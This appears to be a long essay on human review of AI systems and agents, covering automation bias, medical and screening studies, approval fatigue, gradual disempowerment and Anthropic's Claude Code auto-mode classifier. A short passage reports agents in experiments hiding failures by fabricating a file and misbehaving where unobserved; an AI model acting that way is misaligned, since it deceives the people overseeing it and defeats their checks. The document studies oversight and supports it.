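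An AI system's answer is a much more plausible anchor than a number from a wheel of fortune. Researchers at Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. According to the department's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researchers had not expected the pattern to be so clear in experienced clinicians. A later test of the obvious remedy, making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, had disappointing results.

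### Taking over from the machine

A reviewer who only approves or rejects a proposal needs to judge just that proposal, but someone who must take over needs to know what the whole system is doing. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. People build it partly by doing the work, so a person who has only been watching may have little of it when they have to take over.

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit and the autopilot flying level at 35,000 feet. At 2.10 ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot and then the automatic throttle switched off. The flight computers also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift when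 the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

The co-pilot at the controls reacted within seconds by pulling the nose up, when keeping the aircraft's pitch and thrust roughly as they were would have been enough. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew still did not work out what was happening.

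The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off, when the aircraft was already falling fast with its nose up. The stall warning then became misleading, because the computers treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced it. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had switched off, killing everyone on board.

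France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the crew never identified the stall and that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They also criticised the cockpit indications, so the accident does not show that a loss of awareness or skill alone was the cause. But the crew had all the formal authority they needed, and an alarm sounded when the automation disconnected, which does not happen when an AI agent proposes paying a forger.

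Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The best medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

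That is a worrying drop for three months. However, it comes from a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and Sánchez notes that a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of it. Nobody has yet shown how long the effect lasts or whether it occurs in other specialties.

### Does the person improve on the machine?

These mechanisms explain how reviewers might fail, but not whether a company would be better off without reviewers. To find out, researchers have to compare how well a person and an AI system perform together and how well each performs alone.

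Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the human–AI pairs did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This average loss was small, and the results varied a good deal.

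Human-AI pairs outperformed both the humans alone and the AI alone when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
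| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine, while people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for that judgment.

Premise 3 depends on how human review compares with the AI alone, since the alternative to review is to let the system act. Human involvement improved on the AI's results with the birds and worsened them with the hotel reviews. This is uncomfortable for defenders of human authority, because AI systems keep improving and more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews.

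Most of those experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By 26 October 2026 they had 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Again, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the job, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference.

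Even with more capable AI, human-AI pairs have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two working alone, but conversation may help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. Their scores rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and by 16 with the other, which did worse alone than the average person. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

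Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to data from 1,621 people in experiments where the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but could not discuss them with the person. On every item the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who worked alone. A permission prompt, which shows one proposed action and a button to approve it, is much closer to this arrangement than to a conversation.

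All these averages are limited as tests of premise 3 because they mostly weight all errors equally, whereas the safety argument is about rare errors that do great damage. A reviewer could lower overall accuracy and still be worth having if they stopped the worst mistakes. To learn whether reviewers do that, researchers need to see what happens when an AI system goes badly wrong.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

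Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered its own classification of each recording. The participants had read that the system was 96 per cent accurate in validation.

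The researchers had edited the verdicts by hand so that the system would get worse. It was right in 90 per cent of cases in the first block of ten recordings, then in 60 per cent, 50 per cent and finally none. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

When the AI was 90 per cent accurate, the participants were right 81 per cent of the time, so the AI alone would have made fewer errors. When it was 60 or 50 per cent accurate, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people judging the same recordings without it. When all of its verdicts were wrong, they still judged 58 per cent of the recordings correctly, but this was again below the unaided level.

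Few participants realised that the AI was broken. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Anyone who fully understood what was happening in the last block could have scored 100 per cent by always giving the opposite of the AI's answer.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. This did not improve accuracy overall, although it should have protected them from anchoring. In the last block their accuracy was 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for the other participants. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because their unaided first answers stayed about as accurate as before. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues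 tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

The figures also give a rough estimate of the two rates in the break-even rule. In the last block every verdict was wrong, so the participants' accuracy of 58 per cent is also the rate at which they caught errors. If they caught errors at the same rate in the first block, they must have overruled about 16 per cent of the correct verdicts there. Ignoring the time it takes, reviewing the 90 per cent accurate AI would then be worthwhile only if letting a wrong verdict through did at least two and a half times as much harm as overruling a right one. If they caught fewer errors in the first block because they were less suspicious, the ratio would have to be higher.

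For a missed heart defect, a ratio of that size is quite plausible. Premise 3 can therefore hold even if the human makes the AI less accurate, but only where uncaught errors are much worse than false alarms.

The failure in the experiment was more extreme than most real ones, since few systems go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases. But the participants' task was easier, because they had no other patients to see and could replay each sound as often as they liked. A subtler fault can go unnoticed for much longer. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false, which clinicians could hardly have worked out from seeing the alerts one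 patient at a time.

### Why breast screening went better

A large Swedish trial seems to point the other way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent under the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

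Cancers found between screenings were also slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference could easily be chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the extra detections came with more missed cancers. According to Sánchez, an earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

The most important difference from the heart-sound experiment is that the AI worked, so radiologists who leaned towards its suggestions were usually leaning towards the correct answer. The experiments with false ratings and missed cancers showed that a bad AI can also mislead radiologists reading mammograms. Automation bias is compatible with excellent average results, so a hospital's detection rate could improve while its radiologists became worse at catching the AI's remaining mistakes.

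The form of the AI's output may matter too. Screening software can mark a suspicious spot, and a radiologist can check the mark by looking at it. The heart-sound system gave just a verdict, which participants could check only by judging the whole recording again. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking is one reason AI has helped doctors with detection but not with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on complex written cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The model wrote fluent conclusions, and checking one takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. As Sánchez says, nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the invoice case, where an accountant needs only seconds to check a note that the supplier's bank account has changed, but can do little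 with a message that the invoice "looks genuine".

The Swedish programme also used the AI to decide how many radiologists would read each image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. The radiologists were therefore doing more than approving finished answers.

The trial shows that AI improves on radiologists, but it doesn't directly test premise 3, that radiologists improve on AI, because it had no group in which the AI read the images alone. Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer. The radiologist may thus have added to the AI's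 detection rate, but the margins of error are wide enough that the real contribution could be close to nothing.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

An AI agent gives its reviewer far more to check than a mammogram does, often faster than the reviewer can follow. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent means doing less of the underlying work, which weakens the attention, judgement and subject knowledge that supervision requires.

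They add that training could carry the damage into the next system. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users object. Suppose a tired accountant approves any payment that comes with a confident summary. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries over ones that draw attention to a doubtful bank account. The next agent's work would then be easier to approve and harder to check, even though nobody intended this.

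The evidence for this loop is strong at some points and thin at others.

| Link in the argument | What supports it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI weakens the reviewer's skills | The Polish colonoscopy study; studies of critical thinking among AI users | Measured in a few settings, with the cause still uncertain |
| Reviewers of agents fall back on shortcuts | Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct | Observed |
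| Developers use people's approval to train or assess systems | Training on human feedback is common | Established practice |
| Careless approvals make the next system harder to oversee | Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, so approval and quality can come apart | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". Nobody has followed reviewers as they grew tired, then trained a new agent on their approvals and shown that the next reviewers caught fewer of its errors. Such a result is plausible because people's preference for flattering models shows that they can reward qualities that serve them badly.

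Agents may also hide their errors deliberately, a more troubling possibility that is still partly speculative. In experiments, agents have concealed failures from the people they report to, for instance by fabricating a file they could not find. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent could misbehave where it predicts its overseer won't inspect. A reviewer's catch rate on ordinary mistakes would then be a poor guide to their catch rate on deliberate misbehaviour.

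Developers increasingly use feedback from AI models in place of human ratings, which could weaken the loop because a tired user's click may count for less. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback as a corrective. If human ratings count for less, they can do less damage to the next system, but also less to improve it.

### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these problems may be temporary, since people learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete and may also learn how AI agents behave. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

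The evidence for the objection is stronger than that reply suggests. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice round, and only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

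Human-AI pairs did somewhat better when people received feedback. The difference was largest when the AI also explained its suggestions. With feedback, these pairs tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30), and without it they clearly did worse (g = −0.31). Explanations may be of little use to people who never learn whether the explanations were good. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the positive estimate is not clearly different from zero, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test whether feedback causes the improvement.

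This is a good reason not to treat the average loss in the meta-analyses as inevitable. A radiologist who learns the biopsy results, or an accountant who hears back about every disputed invoice, may well become a better reviewer than the volunteers in a 30-case experiment.

But people can adapt to a system without learning to catch its errors. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. That raises their average accuracy, and for most purposes it is sensible. But if the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, people learn in the same way to approve everything. Reviewers need **calibrated trust**, which means relying on the system to the degree that it is reliable in the case at hand. To learn this, they must see enough of its failures to recognise the next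 one. An accountant might process invoices for years before encountering a good forgery, and may discover it only after the money has gone.

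## Removing the human to save time and money

Human reviewers miss many of an AI system's errors, and under the break-even rule, keeping them can cost more than it saves, particularly for small payments. But companies also remove reviewers without doing that calculation.

**Expediency** means dropping human approval because it is slow, costly or tiresome, without evidence that its replacement protects as well. Whether a decision is expedient depends on the reasons for it, whatever the result. A finance director who turns off approvals to get through a busy December has acted expediently even if no forged invoice arrives until March. Nearly all automation is meant to save money, so that aim alone doesn't make a decision expedient. The decision is expedient if nobody checked what the company would lose.

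### Speed, cost and competition

An agent can prepare its next action in seconds and then wait an hour for approval from someone who is in a meeting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an alternative to manual approval in the company's coding agent in March 2026. It explains that under the old default, a user could not start a large task and walk away because the agent would soon stop to ask about a file or a command. In combat, the same delay can get people killed, which makes it harder to decide whether to require human approval.

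Each approval takes little time. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve each of 18 everyday actions by an agent spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. But according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged their users' files, some users face hundreds of prompts in one session. At 8 seconds each, 300 prompts take 40 minutes, and the interruptions to other work probably waste more time than that.

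Competition adds to the pressure. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Copilot CLI and Cursor among the coding products with a mode that skips all approvals. It describes such modes as having the least friction and the least security of the designs it compares. A customer who tries two products will notice the interruptions within minutes, but may never notice the difference in security. A product that asks for more approvals can therefore lose customers long before those approvals prevent an accident.

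Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same thing to happen across the economy. As AI systems become able to make better and faster decisions about investment or supplies, firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that give it up, and might not survive. A manager who sees the danger might still drop the reviewers to avoid losing the firm's business to a competitor that has already done so.

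### Approval fatigue

Habit is a less obvious pressure. After hundreds of approvals in which nothing went wrong, a person has little reason to expect the next one to matter.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this change in public software projects. AI agents submit code to these projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to review. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. They also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code, and those whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most.

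Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, all the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. If the agents' code improved, reviewers may have been right to approve more of it and comment less.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone can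 reread the code later because it stays in the project, but a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who were not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers volunteered and reported their own behaviour, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

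The design of the prompts is partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of damage and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to escape the prompts. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt carefully doesn't help. The reports don't include the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

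Asking for human approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its user about five risky actions with one that asks about hundreds of actions, nearly all of them harmless. Each unnecessary request uses up some of the user's limited attention. By the three-hundredth request, the user is clicking "approve" out of habit and is likely to let a harmful action through.

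Approval fatigue also makes the reviewer look dispensable, because a company seems to lose nothing by removing someone who approves nearly everything. Designers can make the same mistake when they build software that treats past approvals as a guide to what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the person may have been tired or short of time.

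### When small handovers add up

A company that stops checking €100 invoices gives up very little control. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which enough such decisions could lead people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen simply because AI becomes the cheaper or better choice in one role after another, without any AI system seizing power.

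Institutions serve people partly because voters, customers and strikers deliberately influence them, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on its profits funded the state, many more governments might come to resemble them.

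An obvious objection is that people would notice and stop it. Owners don't want to lose control of their companies, and voters can change the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing may not be enough, because a loss of influence in one area weakens people's defences in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their income to AI, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

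The objection is weaker for owners than for voters. An owner who sees competitors drop expensive human review has a reason to drop it too. Voters, unlike a single owner, can impose the same rule on every competitor, so that no firm loses business by being careful. Governments have done this with many costly safety rules. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

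Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and their argument rests on mechanisms and historical comparisons. It does not show that people's influence is already falling, but they suggest ways to find out, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the outcome as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough.

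### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code provides some of the most detailed data on how people hand over authority in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

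Anthropic interprets this mainly as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent work has to step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is quite plausible for software, because developers can usually test code and undo changes before release.

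The same figures are compatible with a decline in supervision. An interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions people stopped or missed. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may therefore be getting better at steering the work while paying less attention to its dangers. Interrupting also can't stop a command that finishes before anyone has read it.

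The rise in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the product's default at the time, so new users started with it regardless of preference. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73 per cent is an upper limit. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent).

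Irreversible actions made up only 0.8 per cent of the sample, which is reassuring about the average tool call, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The safety argument for a human veto applies to these, and the overall percentages don't show how many of them a person had approved.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Six months later, Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default. On 7 August it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In October it said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps on those plans. The current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in VS Code.

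In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier approves actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, since the user can review the edits later. Most riskier actions, such as running shell commands, go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent must look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

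When the classifier allows a command, the user is on the loop at best, and is out of the loop if the command finishes too quickly to stop.

Anthropic justified the change partly by how people had been using the prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of requests for a single action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This suggests that people exercise judgement when they can see the whole task. The 97 per cent figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve that many if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless. Users may also have rejected some plans that were safe but not what they wanted.

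A direct test provides much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, telling them it was a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused six that the classifier had allowed.

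| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 per cent. This is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

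A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, and these testers rarely did. They refused only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, about 5 per cent. At their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, they would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

The total of 943 combines two separate sets of decisions, since the testers never worked alongside the classifier. A person who saw only the few commands that the classifier classified with low confidence might examine them more closely, but might also assume that it had already dealt with anything dangerous.

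Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Asking them less often might have kept their refusal rate nearer 17 per cent, but that would still be far below the classifier's rate.

### Was the change expedient?

Anthropic made the change partly for convenience. In March it presented auto mode as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions, and in August it reported that business users who adopted the mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests. But the company also tested auto mode against the people it would replace. The decision does not meet the definition of expediency for routine commands or for users who approve prompts without reading them.

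Many users had already given up reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. For these people, auto mode may have added a check. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted the case against constant approval requests but pointed out that the classifier would still miss 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

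The evidence has several limits. Anthropic commissioned and published the study, and it benefits when customers give its product longer tasks. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how typical they were. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. A developer who might lose a year's work could well read the prompt more carefully. That extra care probably wouldn't close the gap between 14 and 89 per cent, but it could narrow it a good deal.

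The study also leaves out how often the classifier blocked harmless commands during those sessions. In March, Anthropic had reported a low wrongful refusal rate of 0.4 per cent on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. But the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic said then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand.

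Data from real use support the test result, but less conclusively. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Yan's experiment shows how much people's ability to catch unwanted actions depends on the setting. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that took seven actions nobody had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. Participants who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Those who had a model screen the actions first blocked 53.9 per cent and spent 120 seconds instead of 142. With only 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, the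 difference in blocking could easily be chance.

This human catch rate is far higher than 13.6 per cent, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language and people needed no technical knowledge to judge it. The unrequested actions were also much milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have been happy to have the insurance. The model passed all seven actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. In Claude Code the classifier can block an action itself, so the two results come from different arrangements as well as different people.

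Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, meaning the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. The break-even rule helps to explain why this advice is consistent with the test. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause €10,000 of damage, and that a person takes 8 seconds to check each command at €40 an hour. Ignoring wrongful refusals and the small cost of running the classifier, the two catch rates give these results for every 1,000 commands:

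| Arrangement | Expected loss prevented | Cost of human time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | €1,360 | €89 |
| Classifier alone | €8,900 | None |
| Person added to the classifier | Another €57 | €89 |

Having a person check commands is well worth the cost if there would otherwise be no check at all, but adding a person to the classifier is worthwhile only when a dangerous command would cause more than about €15,600 of damage. Deleting a company's customer database could easily cause more than that. For such commands, it would also be worth having the person spend far longer than 8 seconds on each one, which might improve their catch rate.

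Advising users to switch modes for high-stakes changes is a weak safeguard when the default is the opposite, because they have to recognise such a change and remember to switch. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. An employer who leaves auto mode on for safety-critical work merely because it is the default would be putting convenience first, even if Anthropic was not.

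There is also less evidence for the October extension. Anthropic says its published data are specifically about Claude Code, whereas many users of its other apps are not developers and use them for other things. Yan's participants, who resemble those users more closely than the paid testers do, did not clearly benefit from automatic screening.

### What to ask before removing a reviewer

Anyone who proposes to remove a human should compare the new arrangement with review as people really do it, including the hurried clicks, but a better form of review may also be available. The company could ask for approval of a whole plan, or show in each prompt whether the action can be undone, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. Some improvements help less than expected. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked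 only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, mainly because they set most of their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the assistant's requests.

How the proposer measured the difference matters just as much. Approval rates can't show whether reviewers are careless, and a replacement may be unsafe even after a few months without incident. A company could add fake invoices to its accountant's normal queue, run the same invoices through the software, and count how many fakes each stops and how many genuine invoices each holds. Ideally, someone who gains nothing from the result would run the test.

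The proposal should also specify which actions it covers. Good results with small regular bills are weak evidence of how an agent will handle first payments to unknown accounts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Keeping human approval only for irreversible actions might take very little time or money. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, a session of 300 actions would produce two or three prompts, and a person could spend several minutes on each. The system would have to recognise those actions reliably, which is difficult because a harmless-looking script can delete files.

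Finally, someone must be able to reverse the decision. A Claude Code user can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Restoring human review of invoices requires trained staff as well as a change of settings. Before the company removes its reviewers, it should know who is allowed to bring them back and which employees could still do the work.

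## Assigning decisions to named people

A common kind of rule, such as "Finance approves large payments", leaves out what counts as large, who decides when the finance director can't be reached, and whether the agent pays in the meantime. A company that keeps human approval only where it matters has to settle these points in advance for each kind of action.

A **reserved decision** is one that the agent may prepare but only a named person may take. The agent can match an invoice, look up the contract and draft the payment order, but the accountant decides whether to pay. Any action that the company's list doesn't cover should also be reserved, because otherwise the agent would decide every case that nobody anticipated.

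### Choosing what to reserve

Reversibility is the first thing to consider when assigning a decision, because a human veto is most valuable where nobody can repair the error. Reversibility depends on who can undo the action, until when, and how much money or effort that takes. An accountant can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow with one click, but not one that the bank has already sent.

The next factor is the size of the invoice. On the invented figures used earlier, review pays for itself on invoices above roughly €3,700. That threshold depends heavily on the fraud rate. If 1 in 50 requests to pay a changed bank account were fraudulent, instead of 1 in 1,000, and everything else stayed the same, review would pay for itself above about €180, so the company might as well check every such request.

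The sum is also a poor guide to how an action affects a person. A late payment of €900 is a nuisance to a furniture company, but a freelance translator may need it for rent. Even when the amount is small, a person should be responsible for any decision to reject a freelancer's invoice or accuse a supplier of fraud, and should be able to explain and change it.

The company then has to build the list into the software. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat human authority as a property of a system's design. Their paper is conceptual and concerns military command software, but its four requirements fit an accounts department reasonably well. People must be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Doubtful or serious cases must go automatically to someone more senior, and the model's output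 must not trigger a consequential action by itself.

The requirement about rejecting outputs is easy to overlook. If an accountant has to re-enter the invoice by hand after refusing a payment, each refusal takes ten minutes, compared with one click to approve.

### A table for the invoice agent

The sums below are examples. Where two lines apply to the same payment, both people must approve it.

| Action | Who decides | Deputy | If nobody answers |
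|---|---|---|---|
| File a document or match it to an order | Agent | None needed | The agent goes ahead |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to €3,700 to an account the company has paid before | Agent, up to €7,500 per supplier per month | None needed | The agent goes ahead |
| Pay more than either limit, up to €25,000 | Accountant | Payroll manager | No payment |
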